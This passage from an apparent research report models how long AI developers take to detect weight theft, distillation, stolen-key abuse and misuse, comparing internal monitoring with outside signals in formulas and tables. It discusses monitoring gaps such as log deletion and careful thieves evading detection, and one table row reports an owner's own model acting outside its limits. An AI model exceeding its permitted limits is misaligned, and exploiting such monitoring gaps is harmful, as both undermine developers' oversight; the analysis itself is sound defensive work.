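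Such a search would miss some conversations, because Anthropic has agreed not to store those of certain customers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* warns that offering such agreements to every customer would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. The company has found some attacks made through stolen accounts only by comparing many requests over time, and it is moving towards keeping data for 30 days for its most capable models. But if a victim complained 45 days after an attack, the relevant conversations might already be gone, unless Anthropic had earlier found a reason to save them.

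### How much do outside signals shorten the delay?

Suppose internal monitoring takes an average of 60 days to detect a weight theft. Outside signals can't appear until day 90, when the thief starts using the model openly, and they then take another 120 days on average to reveal the theft. How long would it take, on average, for the first of the two to detect it?

If internal monitoring has the same chance of success every day, it misses 22% of thefts in the first 90 days. After that, the two daily chances are 1 in 60 and 1 in 120, which add up to 1 in 40. The remaining thefts therefore take another 40 days on average. For an internal average of D days, the combined average is

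D × (1 − e^(−90 ÷ D)) + e^(−90 ÷ D) ÷ (1 ÷ D + 1 ÷ 120).

With D at 60, this comes to about 56 days, only four fewer than with internal monitoring alone. With D at 600, it comes to about 170 days. The table also covers the case where half of thieves use the model privately and never produce an outside signal.

| Internal monitoring alone | With outside signals | Thefts that outside signals reveal first | With outside signals for only half of thefts |
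|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 56 days | 7% | 58 days |
| 180 days | 114 days | 36% | 147 days |
| 600 days | 170 days | 72% | 385 days |

Outside signals help most when internal monitoring is poor. An owner with good monitoring won't detect theft much faster with them, but can still use them to check whether the monitoring works. If outsiders kept finding thefts first, the owner would know that its internal monitoring took much longer on average to detect a theft than it had thought.

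In the model, the two kinds of detection are independent, so a thief who is hard to detect internally is no less likely to produce an outside signal. In reality, the most careful thieves are probably good at avoiding both. Suppose internal monitoring takes an average of 60 days to catch careless thieves and 1,140 to catch careful ones, and the two groups are equally common. The overall average is still 600 days. But if only the careless thieves ever use the model openly, outside signals reduce that average to 598 days, rather than the 170 days calculated under independence.

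The model's assumption that daily chances of detection stay constant is also doubtful. Internal monitoring is most likely to detect a theft while the data is leaving. If it misses the transfer, detection becomes less likely as the owner deletes old logs, often after 90 days. Outside signals would then be the only way to discover many of the remaining thefts, so the model may understate their value. However, these signals would start to appear just as the owner was losing the records needed to confirm the thefts.

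Nobody has measured these averages for weight theft, and they all count from the start of the theft. Even the 56-day result is far longer than the 22 hours a thief would need to copy a terabyte at 100 megabits per second.

### Comparison by harm

The lags in this table combine the known cases with the breach studies. They are rough, especially for weight theft.

| Harm and type of signal | Earliest possible signal | Likely lag | False alarms | Value as proof | Can the owner still limit the damage? |
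|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft, internal monitoring | Unusual access before copying starts | Minutes if an alarm catches the transfer; otherwise weeks to years | Many from large legitimate transfers, few from decoys | Strong evidence of copying if the logs survive | Yes, until the transfer finishes |
| Weight theft, outside signals | First leak, sale or open use | Days for public leaks; perhaps never for private use | Few if the owner can compare weights | Very strong with the weights, weaker with answers alone | Very little |
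| Unauthorised distillation | First coordinated requests | Two hours to about seven weeks | Common, since evaluators and resellers behave similarly | Good for the collection of data, weaker for who trained on it | Partly, by stopping further collection |
| Stolen-access abuse | First request from an unfamiliar address | Hours with a spending alert, weeks without | Some, such as a customer's own runaway agent | Good for misuse of the key, poor for the thief's identity | Yes, by cancelling the key |
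| Harmful use by a customer | The first harmful request | Seconds for an obvious request, months for a disguised campaign | Common, since legitimate research can look similar | Good if a victim's evidence matches the owner's records | Partly, by closing the account and warning victims |
| Harmful acts by the owner's own model | The model's first action outside its limits | About ten days to two months in known cases | Few when a victim's records match the owner's | Strong if the owner kept full records | Partly, by stopping the model and warning victims |

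An earlier warning helps most when damage accumulates steadily, as when a thief runs up charges on a stolen API key. In distillation, the first few thousand answers may improve the student model more than the next few thousand, so stopping a campaign halfway could prevent much less than half of the copier's gain.

A warning that arrives after a model's weights have been stolen can still help the owner find out how the thief got in and close that route before the thief returns for the next model. The owner can also warn governments and other likely victims about what the stolen model can do.
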